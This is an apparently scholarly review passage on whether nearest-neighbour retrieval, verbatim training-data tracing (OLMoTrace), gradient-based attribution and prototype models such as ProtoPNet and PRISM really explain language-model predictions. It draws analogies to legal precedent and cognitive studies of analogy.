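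Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained much larger networks of this kind. They built a datastore of 207 billion tokens, over 300 times the size of the one Geng and colleagues used, and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter network to reproduce its neighbour distributions. Mixing this network's predictions with those of a 410-million-parameter model raised the average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above a 12-billion-parameter model's 37.24. The benchmarks included Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tasks that depend on knowledge benefited most.

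Neighbour distributions can help a model answer questions when a network learns from them first. But Wei and colleagues' network began as an ordinary language model, kept training on next-word prediction, and is about 17 times larger than the model it assists, so much of the gain may come from adding a bigger language model. The network also gives readers no passages to assess as testimony, so anyone who wants to know what supports an answer has to search the training data.

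## Do matching training texts explain a model that retrieves nothing?

Most language models predict from their parameters alone, without searching a datastore. Their training texts affect an answer only by having shaped those parameters, and no formula gives any one text a share of the probability, so the idea of contribution doesn't apply. A prediction can still depend on a text, in the sense that it would differ if the text had been missing from the training data. Measuring that difference exactly requires retraining the model. Searching the training data for the answer's words takes much less computation, but the passages found may not be the ones the answer depends on.

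### How OLMoTrace chooses its passages

OLMoTrace, the verbatim tracing tool, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its OLMo language models and their training data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues search 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool looks for the longest runs of tokens in the model's answer that also occur in this data. A run can't cross the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.

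Scanning trillions of tokens for every run would take far too long, so the tool uses a search engine called infini-gram. Infini-gram sorts every position in the training data in advance by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. Each search step halves the part of the list left to search, so about 40 steps are enough to find any phrase.

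To find the longest match starting at a given word, the program searches for the entire rest of the answer from that word on. The training data almost never contains all of it, but one of the two entries next to where it would appear in the list begins with the longest match. The program therefore needs only one search per starting word. An answer of average length, 458 tokens, takes about four and a half seconds.

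The program then measures how rare each run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, which gives what Liu and colleagues call the span unigram probability. It keeps the runs with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens of the answer, which comes to 23 for an average answer. For each run, it fetches up to ten passages, chosen at random if there are more than ten. It merges overlapping runs and also merges passages from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the whole answer as the query.

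To test the ranking, Liu and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate the relevance of documents from 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text on heart attack symptoms would score 0, a text on cancer in general 1, one on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and one on a symptom of breast cancer 3. The first document shown scored 1.82 on average, and the top five scored 1.50. About 63% of the first documents scored 2 or 3. A human expert had rated an earlier version of the tool, and GPT-4o's ratings mostly agreed with the expert's (rank correlation 0.73). Liu and colleagues then used GPT-4o's ratings to adjust the tool's settings, apparently on the same conversations, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

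The ratings measure only whether a document is on the right topic, so a page that contradicts the answer could also score 3.

### What the tool is meant to show

Liu and colleagues introduce OLMoTrace by saying it is critical to understand why language models give certain responses. They call exact matches the most direct connection between an answer and the training data, and they assume as a rule of thumb that texts with the same wording are likely to have influenced the answer. But in their section on limitations, they warn readers not to treat the documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, still groups the tool with methods that look for causes, in its chapter on training-data attribution.

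Some of the suggested uses fit the warning better than others. In one example, OLMo generates the statement that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool finds the same words in a web page. Liu and colleagues suggest that users open the page and judge whether its source is reliable. This use fits the warning because the evidence comes from the page's content and author, and the match only helps the user find the page.

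The mathematical example is harder to reconcile with the warning. OLMo solves a competition problem that requires the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, and the tool finds the same calculation, with its result of 210, in the data from the last stage of training. Liu and colleagues say this helps explain how the model learned arithmetic. But the model might have repeated the line or worked it out, and the match doesn't show which. Asking for similar calculations that don't appear in the training data would be a better test.

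### Matches that arise by chance

Some phrases occur in any large collection of text, so finding them in the training data reveals little about the model. If tokens followed one another at random, the expected number of occurrences of a given phrase would be

$$E = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

where N is the number of tokens in the training data and each p is the frequency of one token in the phrase. The product of the p's is the span unigram probability. Suppose that a phrase has six common tokens, each making up 1% of all text. The product is one in a trillion, so the phrase would occur about 4.6 times in 4.6 trillion tokens by chance alone. A phrase with only three tokens would have the same expected number if each made up 0.01% of the text. Length is therefore a poor measure of how surprising a match is. When Liu and colleagues switched from keeping the longest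 runs to keeping the rarest, the relevance score of the top five documents rose from 1.37 to 1.44.

Real text is much more predictable than this, because each word makes some of the following words likely. Suppose each token has a one in ten chance of appearing given those before it. The expected number of occurrences would then be about 4.6 million for a six-token phrase, 4.6 for a twelve-token phrase, and less than one ten-millionth for a twenty-token phrase. These rough figures suggest that many matches of up to about ten words need no special explanation, especially since language models tend to write predictable text. The span unigram probability ignores word order, so it makes a stock phrase seem much rarer than it is.

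Searching an equally large body of text that the model hadn't trained on could help estimate how many matches are due to chance. If this search produced nearly as many matches, the original ones would be weak evidence of where the answer came from. Liu and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

Even when the model did learn what it wrote from its training data, the documents shown may not have been especially important. Thousands of pages probably connect the Space Needle with the World's Fair, in many different wordings, and the model could have learned the fact from any of them. OLMoTrace shows only the pages that share a long run of words with the answer.

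### Removing the matches and training again

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Ziyu Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's output depends on particular training texts. (Jiacheng Liu, who led the work on OLMoTrace, is a different researcher.) They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly, always taking its most probable token. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

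The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The strictest filter they tried deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed 31% of the training data. A model trained on the remaining data could still complete about 1% of the sequences.

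The researchers picked a few of the surviving sequences at random, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates every time. Many of the examples in the paper are standard text from websites that reuse the same template. On one site, the questions about where a family comes from and what its crest looks like are worded the same way for the McSweeneys and the Ragsdales. A model trained on hundreds of such pages can complete the McSweeney page even if that page wasn't in its training data. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

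These results count against inferring a cause from a match, and against ruling one out because there is no match. If someone had traced the original model's output for a surviving sequence, the search would have found the exact copies, which would have looked like the obvious source. But the model would have written the same text without them. This is another case of overdetermination, with near-copies as the other sufficient causes. A search for the new model's output would find no complete match, although the near-copies in its training data explain the output well.

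The experiment also gives some support for inferring cause from a match. Roughly 60% of the sequences disappeared after the researchers deleted only the exact copies, which made up about 0.05% of the data. Some might have disappeared in any new training run, since two runs rarely produce the same model, but deleting the copies probably caused most of the loss. A match of 50 tokens is therefore fairly good evidence that the matching texts, taken together, were causes. OLMoTrace often highlights much shorter matches, such as the five words "I'm going on an adventure", which it traces to fan fiction about hobbits.

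*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion version of the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. Many of the sequences this model could complete were software licences and other standard text, so the kinds of text that models reproduce at length may be unusually likely to have near-copies in the training data.

In another experiment, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues hid the source of an output. They took three recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at short intervals with random ones, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters. They designed the copies to share no sequence of tokens of a chosen length with the original. After brief further training on the copies, several models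 could complete the original text almost or entirely word for word. The altered copies clearly caused this, but a search for long exact matches would miss them.

### Estimating what a training text changed

Training-data attribution tries to estimate dependence without training the model again. Most of its methods use gradients. The gradient of the loss on a text is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. During training, the program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. The same shift also changes the loss on every other text. If g_z is the gradient for a training text, g_q the gradient for the answer we want to explain, and η the size of the step, then

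$$\text{change in the loss on the answer} \approx -\eta\; g_q \cdot g_z$$

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Take a model with only two parameters, and suppose that the gradient for the answer "Mallaig" is (3, 1). A training text with the gradient (2, 1) gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. With a step size of 0.01, training on it lowers the loss on the answer by about 0.07, which raises the answer's probability by about 7%. A text with the gradient (1, −3) gives 0, so learning it leaves the answer unchanged.

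A method called TracIn adds up these products over the course of training. Influence functions answer a slightly different question, which is how the finished model would differ if a text had counted slightly more in training. They put a correction between the two gradients:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, q) = -\, g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here H is the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the loss as pairs of parameters change together. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

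### Texts that state a fact and texts that teach it

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) compared attribution with word matching. They trained an existing language model, mT5, further on sentences from Wikipedia and picked out facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. They then tested whether each method could find the sentences that state these facts. They scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 100 points if the first correct sentence is ranked first, 50 if it is second, 33 if it is third, and so on. The word-matching method, BM25, scored 77.6 without using the model. The attribution method, TracIn, scored 62.4 at best, and 67.7 when combined with a method that compares the model's internal vectors.

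The order changed when the facts were invented, with TracIn scoring 100 and BM25 87.7. The same invented thing might appear as "entity-4" in one sentence and "IV-entity" in another, which made word matching harder. The original model couldn't have known the invented facts, but it had trained on Wikipedia and may have partly known many of the real ones. If so, sentences about the real facts would have taught it little, and attribution methods would be right to give them low scores.

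The test has a deeper problem. *TRAK* (2023), the paper on another attribution method, describes the test as meant to find the training texts that cause a model to produce a fact, but scored by how well a method finds texts that express the fact. A text can do either without the other, so the test measures support, in the terms used here, and treats it as dependence.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured separately whether a training passage states a fact and how much it affects the model's prediction of that fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and asked it 5,415 factual questions. For each answer, they ranked all 365 million training passages with BM25, with an embedding model called Gecko, and with TrackStar, their own gradient method. They used another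 model to label which passages stated the fact. To measure a passage's effect, they gave the trained model one more training step on it and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. They averaged this change over each method's top ten passages.

| Method | How well it finds passages that state the fact (reciprocal rank, out of 1) | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
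| BM25 | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | +2.11% |

BM25 was twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction about two and a half times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

Many influential passages seem to make a kind of answer more likely in general. When the model gave Addis Ababa as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have predicted the city from the name. When it wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page with repeated notices that an entry was available in English. Other results look like plain errors. For the answer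 that Cadillac began in Detroit, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

The measure of influence favours TrackStar, though. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients in the finished model resemble the answer's gradient, and the effect of one more training step depends on much the same quantity. The extra step also measures what a passage would teach the model now, not what it taught earlier. A passage that taught the model a fact halfway through training may have little left to add by the end, which Chang and colleagues suspect happens with very common facts. Their results are good evidence that a passage can state a fact without being among those that would change the prediction most, but weaker evidence about where the model first learned the fact.

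Influential texts also change as models grow. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that the connection between influential texts and the output was more abstract in larger models. Chang and colleagues compared models from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and found that TrackStar's passages more often stated the fact in larger models and later in training. The first finding suggests that shared wording is a less reliable sign of influence in larger models. The second may suggest the opposite, because BM25, which matches words, is best at finding passages that state the fact.

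Grosse and colleagues also found that a text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. If this applied to the ferry example, "Mallaig is the port for the Skye ferry" would do little to help a model complete "The ferry to Skye leaves from", although it supports the answer just as well as a sentence that mentions the ferry first.

### Why the comparisons disagree

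Later studies have come to different conclusions about whether word matching or attribution finds a fact's source better. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued in *DATE-LM* that earlier tests favoured BM25 because the questions and the training texts used the same words. When they paraphrased text to remove the overlap, attribution methods did better than BM25. Misleading similarity also caused trouble for attribution methods, which did much worse at finding unsafe examples in the training data once the data also contained harmless examples in a similar style, such as polite refusals of dangerous requests.

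Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, changed one feature of the training data at a time to find out what causes the disagreement. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. They then measured what share of these documents each method ranked at the top. TRAK found about 90% when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50 differently worded documents. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero. EK-FAC, a more robust method, fell from 70% to 45% as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50.

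One problem is that standard methods average over all the tokens in a document, when only a few carry the fact. The usual loss worsens this by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Once the model has learned the fact, it may give the crucial token a probability of 0.99, which leaves only 1% of the gradient. A filler word with a probability of 0.2 keeps 80%, so other things being equal it counts 80 times as much as the crucial token. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test, the share of correct documents found rose from 1% to 100%.

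BM25 did well throughout because the made-up function names occurred only in the documents that taught the model about them. So shared words can reliably identify a cause when they appear nowhere else in the training data. A distinctive misprint might also meet that condition, but the sentence about the Skye ferry doesn't, since a large collection of web text will mention both places many times.

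### Doubts about the attribution methods

These studies can show that matching texts aren't the influential ones only if their estimates of influence are accurate. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors and to training that may stop before the model has converged. More fundamentally, they point out that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily mean a similar change in its behaviour.

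*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a differently built model, summarises a related objection. Most gradient methods assume that training always leads to the same, fully optimised model, but the result varies with chance features of the run, such as the order of the training texts. Researchers who base an estimate on one finished model can therefore mistake this variation for the effect of a text, and their estimate may disagree with what happens when they remove the text and train again. Averaging over many training runs would help, but it requires too much computation for a large model.

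Results can also depend on how many texts a method searches. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK with only 300 wrong candidates per fact, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401, but this fell to 0.001 when TRAK searched all 19.6 million sentences.

The most direct check is to remove the texts and retrain the model. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the training texts that each of several methods ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured how much worse it predicted sentences it had generated earlier. Removing the texts chosen by the paper's own gradient method worsened its predictions more than removing those chosen by TrackStar, BM25 or Gecko. The comparison shows that the check is possible, but it includes only five published queries, all based on books from Project Gutenberg, which is too few to settle which method is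 best. Jiao and colleagues note that even approximate versions of the check can require hundreds of training runs, which makes them impractical for the largest models.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution methods by whether they help developers choose training data, though it holds that explanation is what these methods distinctively offer. A method could pass this more practical test by picking texts that are useful in general, yet still name the wrong texts for a particular answer. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting tool helped its users make better decisions without showing how the model had made its decisions.

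## Does showing the neighbours make a prediction interpretable?

Once a model is trained, attribution methods estimate which training texts influenced it, but these estimates are hard to check. Some researchers avoid this problem by building models that predict by comparing each new input with stored examples. They call these models interpretable because people can look at the examples. The kNN-LM also works this way, but much of the argument about example-based models began with image models.

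### This looks like that

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) added a neighbour search to classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. A network processes a picture in layers, and each layer turns it into a new vector. At every layer, the program finds the training pictures with the closest vectors and checks whether their labels match the prediction. If the network classifies a picture as a panda, for example, the program checks whether most of the neighbours are labelled as pandas. The score that measures this match stayed below 10% on distorted inputs and on inputs from categories missing from the training data, while an ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

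Papernot and McDaniel also present the neighbours as explanations that are "easily understood by humans because they lie in the input domain". A neighbour is a picture like the input, whereas a layer's vector is a list of numbers. Anyone can understand a photograph of a panda, but to use it to explain the model's decision, a person has to know why the model placed it close to the new picture.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the comparison into the classifier itself. Their network, ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of birds with the help of prototypes, which are vectors that each stand for a typical part of one species. It computes vectors for a grid of 7 by 7 patches of the photograph, finds the patch closest to each prototype, and turns the distance d into a similarity score:

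$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here ε is a small positive number. The score is near zero when the patch is far from the prototype and grows as the distance shrinks. The network then multiplies the scores by learned weights and adds them up for each species. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

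During training, the program replaces every prototype with the vector of the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that it can display that patch. Chen and colleagues contrast this with methods that fit an explanation to a finished network, and write that their own explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". This claim about contribution is correct, because each prototype's score is a term in the sum.

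### When the network's likeness is not ours

Showing matching patches explains a prediction only if the patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNets on the same bird photographs and showed that the network can give high similarity scores to patches that look different to people and low scores to patches that look alike.

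In one experiment, researchers started with photographs in which a network had matched a bird's head with a prototype of a head. They changed the colour values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for people to notice. The network then matched the head prototype with the bird's stomach, with an even higher score, and still named the right species.

In the other experiment, they compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files. Test photographs of these species scored high against the prototypes when they were compressed in the same way. The scores dropped sharply without the compression, although people can barely see the difference. The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a sign of the species, but a viewer would see only two similar-looking parts of a bird.

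In both experiments, the network used the prototype's score in its calculation, so reporting the score would be faithful, but saying "the network chose this species because the two heads look alike" would be merely plausible.

Hoffmann and colleagues present their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They had to design the noise for the stomach experiment, and they note that training can make the networks more robust, though somewhat less accurate. The compression problem is more worrying in practice, because people often collect images from several sources. It would also be harder to notice in medical scans than in photographs of birds.

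Other researchers have tried to clarify what a prototype stands for. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) show several training patches for each prototype, so that a viewer can work out what the patches have in common, such as a shade of blue. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype after training. That may well help, but Chen and colleagues had designed ProtoPNet so that it would not need explanations after the fact.

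### Visible words and invisible distances

Readers can see exactly which words two passages share and would notice any changed word, whereas nobody can see the noise in Hoffmann and colleagues' photographs. The objection may still apply to text, though, because the shared words may not be what made the two contexts close.

In the rugby example, all four printed neighbours contain "impact on the", the match a reader notices first. The phrase therefore can't explain why the sentence about Warbrick gets nearly all the weight and the one about another rugby club gets almost none.

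Text can have its own version of the compression problem. Suppose most of the Skye passages in a datastore come from timetables and most of the Mull passages come from travel blogs. The network's vectors might then separate the two islands partly by style. A new text about Mull, written like a timetable, could retrieve neighbours about Skye, and a reader would probably attribute the match to the words "ferry" and "leaves from" rather than to the style.

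Ma and colleagues' remedy is easy to apply here, since a kNN-LM retrieves many neighbours for every prediction. But seeing more neighbours with high weights may not help much, because they tend to share many features. Comparing a neighbour with a high weight to a similar one with a low weight, as in the rugby example, is often more useful because it rules out whatever the two have in common.

### Relevant similarity in law

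Any two texts are alike in some ways and different in others, so a likeness between them is a reason to expect the same next word only if it is relevant. Lawyers have long had the same difficulty with precedents, earlier decisions that later courts have to follow.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent applies only if the facts of the later case are the same. No two cases are identical, so theorists require them to be the same in all relevant respects, which leaves open which respects are relevant. In one case, someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The court held the manufacturer liable, although the drinker had no contract with it. The decision might cover only drinks, or everything people consume, or anything that can cause injury if made carelessly. The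 facts and the outcome fit all three rules equally well. Lawyers usually choose between them by reading the court's reasoning.

A datastore entry contains no reasoning. A typical judgment sets out the facts, the legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the question, and the outcome. A kNN-LM's entry has only something like the facts (the context) and the outcome (the next word). An entry that pairs "Boats for Skye depart from" with "Mallaig" doesn't show whether the island, the word "boats" or the phrase "depart from" mattered.

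A reader who knows about ferries can supply the missing ruling, roughly that boats to the same island tend to leave from the same port. This makes the sentence about Skye relevant and the one about Mull irrelevant, even though the Mull sentence shares more words with the new text. But the ruling comes from the reader, and the model may have matched the texts for some other reason.

Courts can also decline to follow a precedent by pointing to a difference between the cases, a practice called distinguishing. Suppose a court has ruled that people must return trust property if the trustee wrongly transferred it to them and they didn't pay for it. A later recipient didn't pay either, but has since used the property as security for a loan. The court may let her keep it, as long as the narrower rule it adopts is consistent with the earlier result.

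A careful reader can distinguish passages in the same way. If the new text is "In winter, the ferry to Skye leaves from", the reader will ask whether the stored sentence describes the summer timetable. In the neighbour part of a kNN-LM, the words "In winter" can affect the prediction only by changing the text's distances to stored passages. They might move it further from a summer timetable or closer to a passage about winter sports.

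The comparison with law has a limit, because a precedent binds judges even when they think it was wrong. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* contrasts this with analogy, where a judge picks an earlier case to help make the best decision now. Nobody has to accept "Mallaig" because a stored sentence ends that way, so at most a neighbour can be useful as an analogy is, and it may have what the encyclopedia calls theoretical authority. Good reasons to think an earlier decision was correct are also reasons to make the same decision again when the facts are the same. Testimony supports a prediction in much the same way, if the likeness is relevant.

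### Being reminded of a case and relying on it

People, too, seem to use one kind of similarity to find an earlier case and another to judge it. In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) had participants read a large set of stories, then later read new ones and write down any old stories that came to mind. Some new stories had similar characters, objects and events to an old story, but a different chain of causes. Others had the same events and causes with different characters and objects.

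Participants also rated how sound each match was, meaning how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other. They gave higher ratings to stories with the same causal structure, but which stories they recalled depended mainly on surface features. In a further experiment, participants could use structure to choose between possible matches, so they hadn't simply forgotten the plots.

Sixteen years later, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (*Reviving inert knowledge*, 2009) still concluded that surface features such as similar characters and settings seem to prompt most remindings. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports general agreement that people draw analogies by matching the relations between things. The evidence on reminding is more mixed. In an experiment by Holyoak and Koh, described in the 1993 paper, surface and structure affected spontaneous recall about equally.

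The 1993 paper also proposes a two-stage computer model of memory called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage retrieves many candidates, and the second selects among them. A kNN-LM has no second stage and uses all the neighbours it retrieves, weighted by distance. A person who reads the neighbours can add that stage by asking whether they are similar in a way that matters, which is a good reason to display them. For example, a reader can see at once that a sentence about a morel is poor evidence about *Mycena maculata*. But judging whether a neighbour supports the prediction doesn't reveal why the network's vectors for the two mushrooms were close.

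### Matching by a rule that people can read

If the trouble lies in a hidden measure of similarity, one solution is to match texts by an explicit rule, as the n-gram model in *Infini-gram* does. The model searches its corpus for the whole text so far. If there is no match, it shortens the text from the front until the rest occurs in the corpus. It then counts which words came next.

Suppose the text is "The last evening ferry to Skye leaves from", and the longest ending of it found in the corpus is "ferry to Skye leaves from". If that phrase occurs five times, four of them before "Mallaig", the model gives "Mallaig" a probability of 0.8. Anyone can check the matches and the rule. If the corpus didn't contain "Skye leaves from", the match would shrink to "leaves from", and the counts would include trains and buses. The reader would see that "Skye" was no longer part of the match and that the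 prediction had little to do with the island. A kNN-LM could fail in a similar way without the distances revealing it.

The drawback is that the rule is rigid. "Boats for Skye depart from" does not count as a match because its last words are different, and any word that never followed the matching phrase gets a probability of zero.

Many ordinary language models contain small circuits, called induction heads, that apply a similar rule to their own input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a text that contains "the cat sat on the mat" and then "The cat" again. The induction head finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of the word that came after it, "sat". *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) notes that exact matches of long sequences are too rare for reliable prediction. It proves that such a circuit can also match contexts that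 are similar but not identical.

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2025) turned this mechanism into an explicit prediction method, the generalized induction head, which Ley and colleagues list among recent work on interpretable next-word prediction. It combines n-gram matching with fuzzy matching, which also accepts phrases that are not identical. Fuzzy matching could recover the sentence about boats for Skye, but it needs a measure of how similar two phrases are. If a trained network provides that measure, readers can see which phrases the model matched and how strongly, but they must again guess why.

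An open rule also doesn't make the matching texts good evidence, since they may all repeat the same mistake.

### Prototypes for a language model

Ley and colleagues, at Harvard University and the company Guide Labs, adapted ProtoPNet to text and called the result PRISM. An ordinary language model multiplies its final vector, z, by a table of numbers, W, to get a score for every item in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. PRISM splits z into parts first. It compares z with a bank of learned prototype vectors and keeps the most similar few, 32 out of 16,384 in the largest version. Each of these gets an activation aᵢ, which is the cosine of the angle between z and the prototype pᵢ. The scores are then

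$$\ell = W r + \sum_i a_i\, (W p_i), \qquad r = z - \sum_i a_i\, p_i$$

where r, the residual, is whatever remains of z after subtracting the active prototypes. Each prototype has a fixed list of scores, Wpᵢ, which shows the words it favours.

In one of the paper's examples, a children's story describes a broken thing that "can be fixed with a little". One prototype mostly raises the score of "bit", another favours "help" and "work", and a third favours "love" and "care".

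An invented example shows how to read such a sum:

| Part of the sum | Mallaig | Oban |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype for Scottish ports | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Prototype for places near Skye | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 2.8 |

The model makes Mallaig e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable as Oban. The ports prototype adds the most to Mallaig's score, but it adds almost as much to Oban's. Without the Skye prototype, and with everything else unchanged, Mallaig would score 2.5 and Oban 2.7. These contributions, unlike those in the kNN-LM, are therefore not shares of a probability. A prototype's effect on the prediction depends on how much more it adds to one word's score than to another's.

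The formula's terms always add up to Wz, whatever the prototypes are. If someone deleted the Skye prototype and recalculated the residual, the residual would change to make up the difference and the prediction would stay the same. Ley and colleagues hold the residual constant when they remove or strengthen a prototype, so the dependence they measure is conditional on that choice.

The prototypes still do more than divide up a sum, because training with them changes the network. It rewards the network for producing vectors that a few prototypes can almost reproduce. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an already trained model, the prototypes supplied at most 72% of the support for the correct word, compared with 94% in a model trained with prototypes from the start.

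### What the prototypes leave out

The residual is the part of the prediction for which PRISM can't show examples. Ley and colleagues tested its importance in a model with 124 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Removing the residual raised the model's perplexity from about 3.5 to 6.6, while removing the prototypes instead raised it to about 11,200. This model's predictions clearly depended mostly on the prototypes, but the residual's contribution wasn't negligible.

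Explanations with fewer prototypes are easier to read but less complete. The correct word's weighted average rank in the lists of words the prototypes favoured was about 5th with 8 active prototypes and about 43rd with 64, so each prototype in the larger set was less informative about the particular word. But removing the residual raised perplexity to about 9.1 with 8 prototypes, compared with 4.2 with 64.

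PRISM's prototypes also differ from ProtoPNet's in that each is more like the centre of a cluster of similar contexts, not a copy of a particular training example. Ley and colleagues chose this because a stored context has only one next word, while many words could reasonably have followed it. "The ferry was" might continue with "late", "full" or "cancelled", and a prototype can represent all of these.

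The drawback is that no single passage has a share in the prediction. The program displays training texts close to a prototype, so the explanation still depends on closeness in the network's own space, and Hoffmann and colleagues' objection applies to that step. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that prototypes can be hard to interpret when this closeness doesn't reflect a meaningful likeness, citing work that includes a human-centred analysis by Davoodi and colleagues (2023).

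Some of the printed prototypes are hard to interpret from their neighbours. One is labelled "psychological concepts" and favours words such as "purpose" and "belonging". Two of its nearest training texts are about the aims of education and both end in "a sense of", so a reader can't tell from them whether the prototype responds to the topic or to that phrase. The labels don't resolve this ambiguity, because another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote them from the same kind of evidence.

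Another prototype, displayed with the text "The Riverwalk in San", ranks "Francisco" first and "Diego" second, ahead of the correct answer, "Antonio", in third. A prototype for years, shown with a text that stops just before the date when America entered the Second World War, ranks 1945 above the correct answer, 1941. Other prototypes may correct such errors in an actual prediction. But these two better explain why the model would predict a Californian or Texan city, or a wartime year, than why it would predict the right one.

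Results from interventions are more encouraging, though all of them are the developers' own. They froze the rest of the 1.6-billion-parameter model and trained a small program to adjust the influence of the model's active prototypes on four multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy rose from 40.58% to 43.30%, while a similar method based on features extracted after training gained 0.32 points. More than half of the total gain came from one test, and the average leaves out tests with only two options, where neither method helped consistently. In one example, the model had answered that an incandescent bulb produces more "white light" than an LED. The program weakened a prototype for colours and strengthened others for electricity and heat, and the answer changed to "heat".

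PRISM performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size when trained on one collection of text, but worse when trained on another. After training on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM averaged 48.95 on seven benchmarks, and the ordinary model averaged 48.89. With the other collection, PRISM scored 47.32 and the ordinary model 49.67.

PRISM has prototypes only at the end of the network. They can show what led from the final vector to the word, but not how the network produced that vector. Ley and colleagues suggest also putting prototypes into earlier layers, so that readers could see which early prototypes activated the later ones.

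### What people do with examples

Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on whether people can understand it, but most of the evidence for these designs is about the models. Chen and colleagues chose not to measure how interpretable ProtoPNet's parts are, and instead pointed to how its method resembles an ornithologist's. In Ley and colleagues' experiment on multiple-choice tests, a program corrected the model's answers. The experiment shows that the prototypes contain usable information, but not that a person reading them would have known what to change.

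Experiments on problem solving suggest how people use examples. Gick and Holyoak asked participants how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy flesh around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Gentner and colleagues report that about 10% of people normally find this solution, compared with about 30% of those who first read a story in which soldiers converged on a fort, and about 75% of those who also got a hint that the story might be relevant. Displaying neighbours automatically gives people such a hint, which helps when the neighbours are good.

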